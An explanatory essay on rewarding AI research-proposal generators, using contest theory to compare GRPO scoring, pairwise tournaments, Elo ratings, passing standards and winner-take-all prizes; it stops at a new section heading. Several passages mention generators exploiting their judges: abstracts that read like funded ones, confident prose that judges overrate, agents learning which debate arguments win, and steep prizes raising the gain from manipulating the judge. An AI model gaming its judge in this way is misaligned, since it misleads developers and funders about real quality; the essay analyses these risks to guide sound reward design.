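# Designing rewards for AI-generated proposals: lessons from innovation contests

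## What is an AI rewarded for when it writes a proposal?

A proposal describes something to be done, such as a research idea, a design or a plan, and somebody usually has to judge it before its results are known. A proposal generator is an AI model, usually a language model, that writes proposals. The judge, which may be a person, a panel or another AI model, scores or ranks them. When developers use the scores to train the generator, they become a reward, which is a number that training pushes the generator to raise. The scoring rule affects both which proposals people keep and what the generator writes next.

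Economists and contest organisers have long studied a similar problem in innovation contests, where a sponsor invites people to submit solutions and pays for the best. The prizes, entry rules and judging criteria change what contestants send in. How much of this research applies to language models is still an open question.

### What proposal generators do

Generated research proposals tend to follow a fixed outline. The standard prompt in *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026) requires a title, research question, hypothesis, method, novelty claims and experimental details.

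One of the best-known proposal generators is Co-Scientist, a group of cooperating AI agents that drafts hypotheses, criticises them and gives the scientist a finished research proposal. Google DeepMind announced a version for individual researchers in May 2026, after previews at companies such as Bayer Crop Science (*Co-Scientist*, 2026). Other systems plan laboratory work in detail. In July 2026 researchers asked Biomni, made by the start-up Phylo, to design a gene-editing experiment. Biomni chose the DNA sequence to insert, planned how to assemble the fragments and grow the bacteria, and supplied a test to check the insertion. *AI参与科研方式发生深刻变化* (Zhang, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report on AI in research, describes this case and also reports the view of Ross King, a computational biologist at Cambridge. King compares AI-written protocols to a soufflé recipe, which is not enough for an inexperienced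 cook, and finds that they look complete but are often unreliable.

Some systems also test the ideas they propose. *ScientistTwo* (2026) tries two candidate ideas in each round of experiments, for up to four rounds, and then drafts a paper. A simulated peer review scores the draft and stops early if the score reaches 8. *Autonomous scientific discovery* (Guo, Di and colleagues, 2026) surveys many such systems, which combine reading, hypothesis generation, planning and experiment in one loop.

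People also use language models to apply for money. The European Research Council received 7,710 applications for its 2027 Starting Grants, up from 4,807 in the previous round, according to Research POP's *ERC Starting Grant Applications Rise by 60%* (2026). With at most 373 grants available, about 4.8% of applicants can succeed. AI has made applications easier to write, but nobody has yet measured how much of the rise is due to AI. The council had also widened eligibility from 2 to 7 years after the PhD to 0 to 10 years. That change cannot explain everything, since applications for Advanced Grants, which go to established researchers, rose 37% over two years, according to The Brussels Times' *EU research grant applications surge 60% amid €594m funding limit* (2026).

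Funders have tried using AI to judge proposals. In a British call for cybersecurity research, AI rejected half the applications before any human had read them (Times Higher Education, *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm*, 2026). Ten days later, after a backlash, the funder, CRANE, promised to look at every application again (Times Higher Education, *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed*, 2026).

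### Why a proposal is hard to score

Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a handbook on training language models, separates training against a program, such as a unit test, from training against a learned judge. A program can check a sum or test code, but proposals mostly need a learned judge. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, explains why this difference matters for science. In mathematics and program search, Zitnik writes, checking a candidate costs almost nothing and is often instant, whereas in biomedicine each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Anyone scoring a plan for a three-year clinical study today can judge only the text.

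Experts who read the same text do not agree very well either. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Yusuf, 2026) examined 2,267 applications to two British research councils. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none, the scores of individual reviewers correlated at 0.24 on average. The best of six language models correlated with individual reviewers at 0.19, only slightly less than the reviewers did with one another. Members of the final funding panels agreed more with one another (0.38) and less with the model (0.14). A single score therefore depends heavily on who gave it, though low agreement does not prove the reviewers wrong, since two experts may reasonably value different things in one application.

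Developers reward a generator for something they can measure immediately, and their choices vary a good deal. *TIGER* (2026) trains a separate generator for each researcher and rewards it for matching that person's taste. The scores come from a reward model (an AI model trained to output scores) fitted to the researcher's annotations. Another model rewrites each idea in neutral wording before scoring, presumably so that style earns no points. A separate judge penalizes flaws, such as an idea based on a nonexistent gap in the literature or a question, method and evaluation plan that don't fit together.

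*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) rewards a generator for writing abstracts that resemble real ones. The generator receives the title of a real project funded by the US National Institutes of Health and writes an abstract for it. A learned judge then estimates how likely the text is to be one of the 45,718 real abstracts in the data set rather than the generator's work, and the reward rises with that estimate. The generator can therefore earn a high reward for an abstract that reads like a funded one, even if the project it describes is poor.

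Data on past awards are an awkward standard for another reason. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) trains its generator on 4,414 awards from the US National Science Foundation, with the language model GPT-4.1 as a judge inside the reward. The foundation does not publish the original applications, so another model, GPT-5.1, reconstructed a plausible plan for each project from its later results. These reference proposals therefore describe funded, completed work, and GPT-5.1 had the results as input when it wrote them.

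### Selection and training

Suppose a generator writes four proposals for one research question and a judge scores them 8, 6, 6 and 4. The simplest way to use the scores is best-of-n, which keeps the highest-scoring of n proposals, here the 8, and discards the rest. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, stresses that best-of-n does not modify the underlying model. If the generator is given the same question again, it will draw on the same range of proposals as before, good and bad.

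Training changes the range of texts the generator writes. After enough rounds, it writes more texts like the one that scored 8 and fewer like the one that scored 4, even when no judge is present. The survey *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction between methods that search harder when the model is used and methods that change the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output.

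The two can be combined. In rejection sampling, the developer picks the top-scoring answers and then trains the model to imitate them. Lambert reports that successful versions have used 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt. In Co-Scientist, by contrast, one agent ranks hypotheses in a tournament of pairwise comparisons and another refines and combines the highest-ranked ones, so the ranking affects later drafts within a single session.

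The distinction matters most when the judge is wrong. If the judge overrates confident prose, best-of-n does only a little harm, because the sponsor gets the most confident of the proposals that the generator would have written anyway. Training can compound the flaw, because the generator writes more confidently with every round and may end up producing proposals that it would hardly ever have written at the start.

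### How a score changes the generator

Training on a judge's scores is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and a reward makes the successful ones more likely. For a proposal generator it goes like this:

1. The developer supplies a prompt, for example a research question with some related papers.
2. The generator writes several proposals. It picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random according to probabilities that its parameters determine, so one prompt yields different texts.
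3. The judge gives each proposal a score.
4. An optimisation program adjusts the parameters slightly, so that the tokens of well-scored proposals become more probable and those of badly scored proposals less probable.
5. The cycle starts again with new prompts and the adjusted generator.

Step 4 needs a standard for "well-scored", because a 6 from a harsh judge means more than a 6 from a generous one. *DeepSeekMath*, a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which uses the average score of a group of attempts at the same prompt as the standard. An older method, PPO, trains a second network to predict how well an answer should do. GRPO saves memory by doing without that network.

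For a group of $G$ proposals with scores $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of proposal $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. In the example the mean is 6. The squared differences from it are 4, 0, 0 and 4, their average is 2, and the standard deviation is the square root of 2, about 1.41.

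| Proposal | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | +2 | +1.41 |
| B | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 4 | −2 | −1.41 |

Training makes A more likely and D less likely. B and C have no direct effect, although a 6 may be a perfectly respectable score. (Some programs divide the sum of squares by $G-1$ instead of $G$, which turns 1.41 into 1.22; *OR Else* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on this convention.)

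Advantages depend only on the differences between scores within the group. Scores of 4, 2, 2 and 0 would give the same advantages, so four poor proposals would provide the same training signal as four decent ones. If all four scored 6, every advantage would be zero and the generator would learn nothing from the group.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives a judge's faint preference, which may be noise, as much influence on the generator as a clear one. If the scores are 6.2, 6, 6 and 5.8, the differences are a tenth of what they were in the first group, but so is the standard deviation, and the advantages are again +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Lambert describes this as a bias towards prompts on which scores vary little. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division, so the highest and lowest advantages are +2 and −2 in the first group but only +0.2 and −0.2 in the second. The drawback, according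 to Lambert, is less weight on hard prompts where one attempt in many succeeds. That argument comes from tasks with right and wrong answers. The case for omitting the division looks stronger for proposals, where reviewers agree as poorly as they did in Yusuf's data, but this is an inference and would need a test.

GRPO also assigns one advantage to the whole text. If proposal A scored 8 because of a clever experiment and despite a careless budget, the update makes both more likely, and only comparisons over many proposals can separate their effects. GRPO keeps each update small by limiting how much a change in a token's probability can count and by penalizing drift from a reference version of the model.

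*Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (2026) samples only four research ideas per prompt, scales their rewards from 0 to 5 and normalises them within that group, using DAPO, a relative of GRPO. It limits ideas to 256 tokens during training, roughly the length of an abstract, which leaves little room for the details that would show whether a plan is workable.

### The parts of an innovation contest

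An innovation contest has a sponsor who sets the problem, solvers who enter, judges, one or more prizes, and rules on who may enter, in what form and by when. Challenge Works, a British organisation that has designed and run more than 100 prizes, says in its guide *10 Must-Reads on Prizes* that contests are appealing because the sponsor specifies the goal and leaves the method to the solvers, which attracts people a grant committee might never have considered. Some contests pay the first entrant to reach a target. Others pay the best entrant at a deadline, which favours quality and novelty but makes judging harder.

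The classic case is the Longitude Prize of 1714, in which the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a practical way of finding a ship's longitude at sea and left open whether the answer would come from astronomy or clockmaking. Kaggle, a modern platform, runs data analysis contests on the same principle. A sponsor posts a data set and a prize, entrants upload predictions, and the site automatically scores them against withheld answers.

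Both examples reward something the judges can test. Judges can't do this in a contest for written plans or in most grant competitions. When the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) invited proposals for AI alignment research, it assessed more than 800 applications for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team capability, then shortlisted 101 and funded 60 (UK AISI, *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*). Judging the output of a proposal generator is a similar task.

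### What corresponds and what does not

| | Innovation contest | Training a proposal generator |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Sets the problem and pays | Developer who writes prompts and chooses the reward |
| Solvers | Separate people or teams | Repeated samples from one set of parameters |
| Entry rules | Eligibility, format, deadline | Format, length limit, number of samples |
| Judge | Panel or measured test | People, a reward model or a prompted language model |
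| Prize | Money and reputation; losers get nothing | Positive or negative change in a text's probability |
| Cost of effort | Solver's time and money | None to the model; developer pays for computing |
| Fear of loss | Can deter entry or bold ideas | None in the human sense |
| Extra entry | Often expensive | Cheap |

The upper half of the table fits quite well, even in its details. For example, the grant-abstract generator in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* is subject to a literal entry rule, because a text reaches the judge only if it is between the required opening and closing marks.

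Much of the economics of contests concerns people who weigh their chance of winning against the effort required. According to Challenge Works, teams competing for the $10 million Ansari X Prize spent over $100 million. A sponsor can count on such spending only because people choose to make it. A language model makes no such choice, so a smaller reward does not lead it to opt out. It may still produce short or careless proposals, but the cause would be what earlier training updates reinforced.

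The four samples in GRPO come from one model, so they aren't rivals like the solvers in a contest. A losing solver keeps its own ideas and habits, but when proposal A wins in GRPO, the update changes the model that wrote all four. This is one reason to watch for proposals becoming more alike, a danger suggested by the title of *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026).

Easily produced entries also cause problems for contests. Narayanan, in *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on*, lists grant proposals, business bids and hackathon entries among the texts that AI has made easier to produce. The effort of writing one used to deter casual entrants. A developer who samples proposals from a generator never had that limit on entries, and has to decide how many to generate.

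Contest research is therefore best used as a source of hypotheses to test on models. If people try riskier ideas when only first place pays, a generator might too, though the cause would be the way its training updates are calculated rather than an appetite for risk. An experiment could easily find the opposite. *MACC* (Oyama, Sakurai and Kashima, 2026) takes this approach, drawing on contest theory to design a shared workspace in which AI agents from different owners compete and earn rewards, including for reproducing one another's results. So far it offers research questions and a testbed design, but no findings.

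Economists have begun to work on incentives for AI agents more generally. UK AISI's research agenda *Economic Theory and Game Theory* points out that training can change what an AI agent wants in response to what it did before, a complication most economic models leave out. The institute funds a team led by Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT that studies how rules and information could steer such agents.

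## Should proposals be scored alone or against one another?

A judge can read one proposal at a time and give each a number, which machine-learning researchers call pointwise scoring. Or the judge can read two or more proposals together and pick the better ones, which produces a ranking after enough comparisons. Employers choose similarly between paying people for their output and paying them for their rank among colleagues. Economists call a contest that pays by rank a rank-order tournament.

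### Effort, luck and the gap between prizes

Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, asked when an employer does as well by paying for rank as by paying for output. In their model, two workers, $j$ and $k$, each choose how much effort $\mu$ to invest. Effort costs $C(\mu)$, and each extra unit costs more than the one before. Output is effort plus luck:

$$q_j = \mu_j + \varepsilon_j$$

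Each worker's luck is independent of the other's and averages zero. The employer sees output but cannot tell how much of it came from luck. The worker with the larger output receives $W_1$ and the other receives $W_2$, however small the difference.

Worker $j$ wins if $\varepsilon_k - \varepsilon_j$ is smaller than $\mu_j - \mu_k$, in other words if the rival's advantage in luck is smaller than $j$'s advantage in effort. Write $G$ for the cumulative distribution of that difference in luck and $g$ for its density. The probability that $j$ wins is then $P = G(\mu_j - \mu_k)$, and $j$ expects to earn

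$$P\,W_1 + (1-P)\,W_2 - C(\mu_j)$$

It pays $j$ to add effort until the last unit costs as much as it brings in:

$$(W_1 - W_2)\,g(\mu_j - \mu_k) = C'(\mu_j)$$

Since the workers are identical, they choose the same effort in equilibrium and the difference between them is zero. That leaves the two-player condition:

$$C'(\mu) = (W_1 - W_2)\,g(0)$$

The left side is the cost of a little more effort. The right side is the gap between the prizes multiplied by how much a little more effort raises the chance of winning. If luck follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, then $g(0) = 1/(2\sigma\sqrt{\pi})$, or about $0.28/\sigma$.

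Suppose effort costs $\mu^2/2$, so that $C'(\mu) = \mu$. With a prize gap of 100 and $\sigma = 10$, each worker chooses an effort of about 2.8. Doubling the gap doubles effort to 5.6, and doubling the noise halves it to 1.4. Raising both prizes by the same amount changes nothing except how many people want to enter. (The model does need some luck. If $\sigma$ is too small, the two workers may have no stable pair of effort levels to settle on.)

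An employer can make up for noise by widening the gap between prizes. Lazear and Rosen show that competition between employers leads to a gap that produces the same effort as paying each worker the full value of their output. For workers who don't mind risk, ranking therefore has no advantage as an incentive. Its advantages lie in measurement, because it is often cheaper to see who did better than to measure how well each person did. In their example, this is why firms pay salespeople by the sale but make executives compete for promotion.

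### Errors that cancel and errors that stay

Ranking also removes any error that affects all the entries equally. Suppose two proposals deserve scores of 7 and 6. A lenient judge adds 2 points to each and gives 9 and 8, while a harsh judge takes off 2 and gives 5 and 4. If the sponsor pays £1,000 a point, the better proposal earns £9,000 from the lenient judge and £5,000 from the harsh one. If the sponsor pays by rank, the better proposal wins with either judge.

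Comparing two proposals adds the error in judging the rival. Suppose a judge's error on each proposal has a variance of 1, and leniency varies between judges with a variance of 4. A single score then has an error variance of 1 + 4 = 5. The difference between two scores from the same judge has an error variance of only 1 + 1 = 2, because the leniency cancels out. But if leniency had a variance of just 0.25, the single score would be more accurate, with an error variance of 1.25 against 2.

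Green and Stokey (1983), in *A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts*, extended this reasoning to any number of workers who dislike risk. When there is no common error, individual contracts are better than a tournament, which only exposes each worker to the luck of the others. When the common error is large enough, the tournament is better. With a very large number of workers, a worker's rank becomes so informative that the employer does as well as one who could observe the common error directly.

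Errors that affect only some proposals do not cancel. If a judge gives an extra 2 points for a confident tone and only the weaker proposal has one, that proposal comes first in the scores and in the ranking. Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation*, dealt with two such errors directly while training models for role-play. Their judge compares every pair twice with the order swapped, and training ignores the pair if the verdicts conflict. Winners also earn less for length, so a winning answer twice as long as the shortest winner gets half the reward. (They add a separate reward for diversity.)

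### What is left when effort costs nothing

Nothing in a proposal generator corresponds to the cost of effort on the left side of the two-player condition, so a wider gap between prizes can't increase its effort. GRPO also removes the size of the prize by dividing by the standard deviation, so rewards of 100 and 0 have the same effect as rewards of 1 and 0.

The term $g(0)$ does carry over, because it depends only on how noisily the sponsor measures quality. If one proposal is one point better than its rival and the judge's error on each has a standard deviation of 1 point, the better proposal wins 76% of the time. With a standard deviation of 3 points, it wins only 59% of the time, so about two in five of these comparisons reward the generator for the worse proposal.

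Ranking also cancels errors common to all the scores when the proposals are AI-generated, but GRPO already does this with ordinary scores by subtracting the group's average. Lazear and Rosen's best-known argument for ranking is therefore little reason for a developer who uses GRPO to switch, as long as one judge scores the whole group and is equally lenient to every proposal.

That condition fails near the top of the scale. If a judge adds 4 points to every score but can't go above 10, then 8, 6, 6 and 4 become 10, 10, 10 and 8, and the best proposal ties with the next two. The case for comparing proposals in training rests mostly on failures like this, where a judge who reads them one at a time can't tell them apart.

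*GRRM* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods in machine translation, having the same models score translations one at a time and then as a group. Gemini 2.5 Pro put 56% of pairs in the right order when scoring one at a time and 70% when scoring as a group. DeepSeek-R1 improved from 52% to 68%, and random guessing would get 40%. On a set of hard passages full of idioms and slang, Gemini went from 51% to 89%. Many of the failures were ties, because a judge that sees one translation at a time tends to give top marks to everything that looks fluent. However, the hard set paired an expert's translation with one from a weak model, so the right answer was clearer than it usually is with two research plans.

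Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found the same bunching in *ArenaRL*, which covers longer tasks such as planning a trip. As the generator improves, its answers become more alike and their scores crowd together, for example between 0.8 and 0.9 out of 1. When the judge scored the same answers repeatedly, its scores for one answer varied about as much as those for different answers. GRPO magnifies such noise when the scores are close together.

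A judge is well calibrated if a 7 means the same quality for every question and at every stage of training. This is hard to achieve for long texts judged on several criteria. GRPO works without calibration because it compares only answers to the same prompt, but a developer needs it to set a passing score.

### A tournament inside the training loop

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tournament-GRPO*, replaced scores with a knockout competition. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to write research reports with the help of web search, and used the larger Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. Before training, GPT-4o wrote a rubric of five to seven criteria for each question. The reward then comes about as follows:

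1. The generator writes eight answers to one prompt.
2. A program shuffles them and divides them into groups of two or four.
3. The judge reads each group with the rubric and picks a fixed number of winners, one from each pair or two from each four.
4. Every winner gets one point and goes on to the next round, until one answer is left (with pairs) or two (with fours).
5. The program repeats the whole tournament $M$ times with fresh shuffles and adds up the points.
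6. It rescales the totals so that the best answer in the group gets 1 and the worst gets 0, and adds 1 point for correct format. GRPO turns the results into advantages.

In a single tournament of paired comparisons, the champion gets 3 points, the runner-up 2, the losing semi-finalists 1 each and the other four none. If all eight proposals have the correct format, the advantages are +2.02 for the champion, +1.07 for the runner-up, +0.12 for each losing semi-finalist and −0.83 for each of the other four.

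The draw matters a good deal. Even if the judge never makes a mistake, the second-best answer has a one in seven chance of meeting the best in the first round and earning no reward. Repeating the tournament averages out this bad luck.

One of the logged examples is a proposal in the strict sense, a research methodology for studying how poor sanitation affects people in low-cost housing in South Africa. The top answer set out how to choose neighbourhoods and participants. An answer that scored zero had a similar plan but weaker organisation and garbled phrases, including the heading "Queenship and Reliability". The top answer scored 3 points in total over two tournaments. The champion of each tournament earns 3 points, so each champion must have lost in the first round of the other tournament. A consistent judge would have chosen the same champion both times, so this judge's choices depended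 partly on which answers were compared with each other or the order in which they appeared.

Yang and colleagues tested the trained models on Deep Research Bench, a set of open-ended research tasks. The untrained model scored 32.13.

| Reward during training | After epoch 1 | After epoch 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score per answer | 38.60 | 32.14 |
| Explicit rubric scoring, criterion by criterion | 42.79 | 41.20 |
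| GDPO (criteria scored and normalised separately) | 40.61 | 50.71 |
| Exhaustive pairwise comparison | 46.25 | 50.57 |
| Tournament in pairs, $M=3$ | 52.28 | 47.81 |
| Tournament in fours, $M=8$ | 41.17 | 55.09 |

The best tournament beats everything else after the second epoch. It leads the strongest alternative, GDPO, which scores every answer alone, by 4.38 points. The paper gives this lead as 4.52 points, but that is the lead over exhaustive pairwise comparison, which did slightly worse than GDPO.

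Even that probably overstates the advantage of tournaments. Yang and colleagues tried ten tournament settings and trained each model only once, so the best of the ten was more likely to have scored well by luck than any single competing method. Four of the ten finished below both GDPO and pairwise comparison, and the average of all ten was 51.8, about one point above GDPO. More repeats did not reliably help either. Tournaments of four scored 53.64 with two repeats, 46.04 with three and 55.09 with eight. The setting that led after the first epoch later lost ground, and the one that finished highest had been the worst of the ten after that epoch.

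Qwen2.5-72B judged this evaluation and had also supplied the training rewards, so the scores could partly reflect how closely the models had been fitted to its scoring. Yang and colleagues therefore checked the first-epoch models with Qwen3-30B, a judge not used in their training. The tournament models scored between 38.6 and 43.1, compared with 35.5 for pairwise comparison and 33.5 for GDPO. Their lead is therefore unlikely to come only from fitting one judge's scoring, although Qwen3-30B belongs to the same model family and did not score the second-epoch models. On HealthBench-Professional, a medical test, the best tournament led pairwise comparison by less than a point (52.54 to 51.69).

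Comparing proposals is also slower than scoring them alone. The first epoch took about 11 hours with pointwise scoring, 68 with three tournaments per prompt, and 89 with all 28 pairs.

### How many comparisons does a ranking need?

It is surprising that a tournament with 21 comparisons beat one that compared all 28 pairs, since the full set contains more information. In *ArenaRL*, comparing all pairs did better, as one would expect. Zhang and colleagues tested five formats on travel planning, with eight plans per prompt, and measured how often the trained model's plans beat a fixed set of reference plans.

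| Format | Comparisons for 8 plans | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 0 | 16.4% |
| Every plan against one anchor | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system | about 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded knockout | 14 | 32.5% |
| Round robin (every pair) | 28 | 32.9% |

The seeded knockout nearly matches the round robin with half the comparisons. The generator first writes an anchor plan by always choosing the most probable next token. The judge then compares the other seven plans with the anchor, and the results are used to arrange the draw so that the strongest plans don't meet early. Random draws did worse, even when a plan had to lose twice to be eliminated. The result in *Tournament-GRPO* may differ because a knockout gives the champion a much larger share of the reward than a win rate does. The difference could also be due to chance, since each method had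 only one training run.

After the knockout, a plan's place determines its reward. If the best plan has rank 0 and there are $N$ plans, then

$$r_i = 1 - \frac{\text{rank}_i}{N-1}$$

Four plans would get 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, whether the winner was brilliant or only a shade better than the next.

In the main experiment, the seeded knockout reached a win rate of 41.8% on travel planning, while GRPO with pointwise scores stayed at its starting rate of 16.4%. On research reports, the knockout reached 64.3% and GRPO 25.2%, and the knockout model produced a valid answer 99% of the time, against 17% for GRPO. These gaps may overstate the benefit of ranking, because the knockout judge also read the model's reasoning and tool use, while the GRPO judge saw only the final answers. The experiment can't separate the effect of ranking from that of the extra information.

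### Elo ratings in Co-Scientist

Google's Co-Scientist runs its tournament of hypotheses on Elo ratings, a system from chess. Each competitor has a rating, and the gap between two ratings gives the expected result of a match. For A against B it is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

After the match, A's rating changes by $K(S_A - E_A)$, where $S_A$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026), which rates language models that play the board game Go, sets $K$ to 32. A hypothesis rated 1,400 has an expected score of 0.76 against one rated 1,200, so with $K = 32$ it gains about 8 points for a win and drops about 24 for a loss.

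*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a Ranking agent runs matches between hypotheses as simulated scientific debates. The default criteria are fit with the research goal, plausibility, novelty, testability and safety. Another agent looks for patterns in the debates and passes them on to the agents that write and review hypotheses.

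Across 203 research goals, Elo ratings rose steadily during each run, and the latest hypotheses had the highest. Because old and new hypotheses compete in one pool, the ratings show that the judge tends to pick later hypotheses over earlier ones, which a ranking within a single batch could not reveal. It is less certain that the later hypotheses are better science, because the same model, Gemini 2.0, writes and judges them, and the agents learn during the run which arguments win debates. Gottweis and colleagues note that Elo is not based on independent ground truth.

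In a small human check, experts ranked the output of four AI systems on 11 goals. Co-Scientist came first with an average rank of 2.36, a narrow lead given that the four ranks average 2.5.

Elo also assumes that each competitor has a single, fixed strength. A written hypothesis doesn't change between matches as a chess player might, but a judge may prefer A to B for its novelty, B to C for its plausibility and C to A because it is easier to test. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) found that Elo still predicts results well on data that break the assumption, though its accuracy depends heavily on the number of matches. A rating of 1,500 on one research goal can't be compared with 1,500 on another, because the ratings come from separate pools. *DataTrace* (2026) makes a similar point about AI agents, whose ratings are comparable only if they share the same tasks, tools, prompts, budget and starting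 ratings.

### The best of a bad group

A ranking always has a winner, even if all eight proposals are bad. In *ArenaRL*, the average reward in every group is 0.5 by construction, so a developer can't tell from it whether the generator is improving or getting worse. Yang and colleagues make the same point about their own rewards and measure progress with outside tests. Yang, Cheng and colleagues argued for comparison within groups, but they returned to scoring each translation individually, next to a human reference, when they wanted to compare whole systems.

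Ranking proposals against one another produces a winner even when all of them are bad. How much harm this does depends on what the ranking is for. A funder who pays for the best of eight hopeless proposals wastes the money. In training, reinforcing the best of a bad group is often right, because a weak generator can only improve from its current level. GRPO does this even when each proposal is scored alone. But ranking can mislead training when every proposal in the group has the same fatal flaw, such as an experiment that can't answer its question. The judge must still pick a winner, so it will choose on some other basis, perhaps style.

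Contest organisers deal with this by setting a minimum standard. The Netflix Prize, launched in 2006, went to the best algorithm for predicting film ratings only if it was at least 10% more accurate than the company's own. In the 2004 DARPA Grand Challenge, a race for driverless cars, the best vehicle covered 7.32 miles of a 142-mile course, so nobody won.

Both examples come from *Tournaments with a Standard* (Drugov, Ryvkin and Zhang, 2024), which adds a passing score to Lazear and Rosen's model, so that a contestant has to place well and also pass. If the organiser wants as much effort as possible from a fixed budget, the best passing score is always at a mode of performance, meaning a level around which results cluster. If the distribution has a single peak, this is the most common level. The score belongs there because it motivates people only if a little more effort might get them over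 it, and this is most likely where most of the results fall.

With normally distributed luck, each contestant then has a one in two chance of passing. For two contestants and a single prize, the formula gives an incentive of $0.34/\sigma$ per unit of prize money, about a fifth more than the $0.28/\sigma$ without a standard. However, a quarter of the time nobody passes. An organiser who wants to keep unspent prize money should set a higher standard. The standard also affects how much prizes should differ between ranks.

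A generator also learns most from a bar near its usual level, though effort isn't the reason. If the reward depends only on passing, a generator trained with GRPO learns from a group only when some proposals pass and others fail. With eight proposals per group and a pass rate of one half, all eight pass or all eight fail in fewer than 1% of groups. With a pass rate of 5%, all eight fail in 66% of groups. A sponsor may need a much higher bar before a proposal is worth carrying out, so a developer could start low and raise the bar as the generator improves.

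A reward can also combine a standard with a ranking by giving zero to every proposal that fails the standard, whatever its rank. If all of them fail, all the advantages are zero, so the generator isn't rewarded for the most polished of eight failing proposals. *Tournament-GRPO* has a weaker version of this. It adds a point for correct format to the tournament reward, so a first-placed answer in the wrong format earns as much as a last-placed answer in the right one.

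But a passing score makes calibration necessary again. If the bar is 6 and two proposals deserve 6.5 and 5, a judge who adds 1.5 points passes both and a judge who takes off 1 passes neither. Drugov and colleagues suggest that deciding whether work passes is arguably no harder than deciding which of two pieces is better. The translation results make their claim doubtful for language models, at least when quality is a matter of degree. It is more plausible when the judge is checking for specific defects, such as a missing control group.

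The developer can also ask the judge whether each new proposal is better than a fixed reference proposal. Because the judge is still only comparing, general leniency cancels out, and a rising win rate would show that the generator is improving by the judge's standards. Lazear and Rosen noted that competing against a fixed standard gives the same incentives as competing against a rival, with half the variance from luck. Zhang and colleagues measure progress in much this way, using the same reference plans throughout, although the anchor they use in training comes from the generator itself. Once nearly every proposal beats the reference, the comparison no longer separates good proposals from better ones, and the developer has to find a stronger reference.

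## Should only the best proposal be rewarded?

A ranking of proposals does not determine how much each place should earn. Winner-take-all contests give the whole prize to the top entry, while others divide the same money among several entries. Training rewards vary in the same way. *ArenaRL* lowers the reward by equal steps from one rank to the next, while *Tournament-GRPO* gives the champion a large share. Paying only for the best proposal seems reasonable for a sponsor who can carry out only one, but whether it works depends largely on the risks that contestants then take.

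### Few winners make risk worthwhile

*Modifying Variability and Correlations in Winner-Take-All Contests* (Gaba, Tsetlin and Winkler, 2004) considers contestants who can make their results more or less variable. Whatever their rivals choose, they have a better chance with a riskier entry when fewer than half of the contestants win, and with a safer one when more than half win.

If only one entry in ten wins, an average entry loses, so a contestant has a better chance with a riskier one. The risk makes an outstanding result more likely. It also makes a terrible result more likely, but that doesn't matter because missing the prize by a lot is no worse than missing it by a little. If nine in ten win, an average entry is good enough, and taking more risk only raises the chance of losing.

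Suppose nine proposals score around 6, with a standard deviation of 1. A tenth contestant can submit a similar proposal or a risky one, which averages only 5 but has a standard deviation of 3. If scores follow normal distributions, the tenth contestant's chances are:

| Number of winners | Safe proposal | Risky proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 21% |
| 2 | 20% | 26% |
| 3 | 30% | 30% |
| 4 | 40% | 34% |
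| 5 | 50% | 37% |

The risky proposal has twice the chance of first place although it is a point worse on average. With three winners the advantage is gone, and with five the risk is a handicap. (If both proposals averaged 6, they would draw level at five winners, which is half the field.)

The sponsor's interest differs from the contestants'. The best proposal scores 9.6 on average if all ten contestants take the risk, compared with 7.5 if they all play safe. Even a sponsor who carries out five proposals does better with risky ones, because the top five then average 7.2 instead of 6.7. But if the five winners get equal prizes, every contestant is better off playing safe, because a 10 earns no more than a 7.

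Training on the average score has a similar effect. Suppose a generator writes safe proposals nine times out of ten and risky ones otherwise, and its average score is 5.9. Risky proposals score 0.9 below that on average, so training makes them rarer, even if the sponsor will use only the best of ten. GRPO also caps the advantage an exceptional proposal can receive. In a group of ten, the maximum is 3 (the square root of 9). A proposal that scores 7 while the others all score 6 already reaches that maximum, so a score of 10 would not increase its advantage.

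Now suppose the developer gives a reward of 1 for first place and 0 for anything else. In a group with one risky proposal, that proposal earns 0.21 on average and each safe one earns 0.09, so training makes risky proposals more common. They keep spreading even when most proposals are risky, because a safe proposal among nine risky ones comes first only about 4% of the time.

These figures assume that the score measures quality. If risky proposals have more variable scores only because the judge makes larger mistakes about them, a prize for first place favours proposals that the judge overrates. (A steep prize also increases the gain from manipulating the judge.)

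Gaba and colleagues also found that when few contestants win, it helps to have results that aren't closely correlated with rivals' results. For example, if nine teams build their plans around the same new sensor and it disappoints, a team with a different design has little competition. When many contestants win, it is safer to take an approach similar to everyone else's.

### One prize or several?

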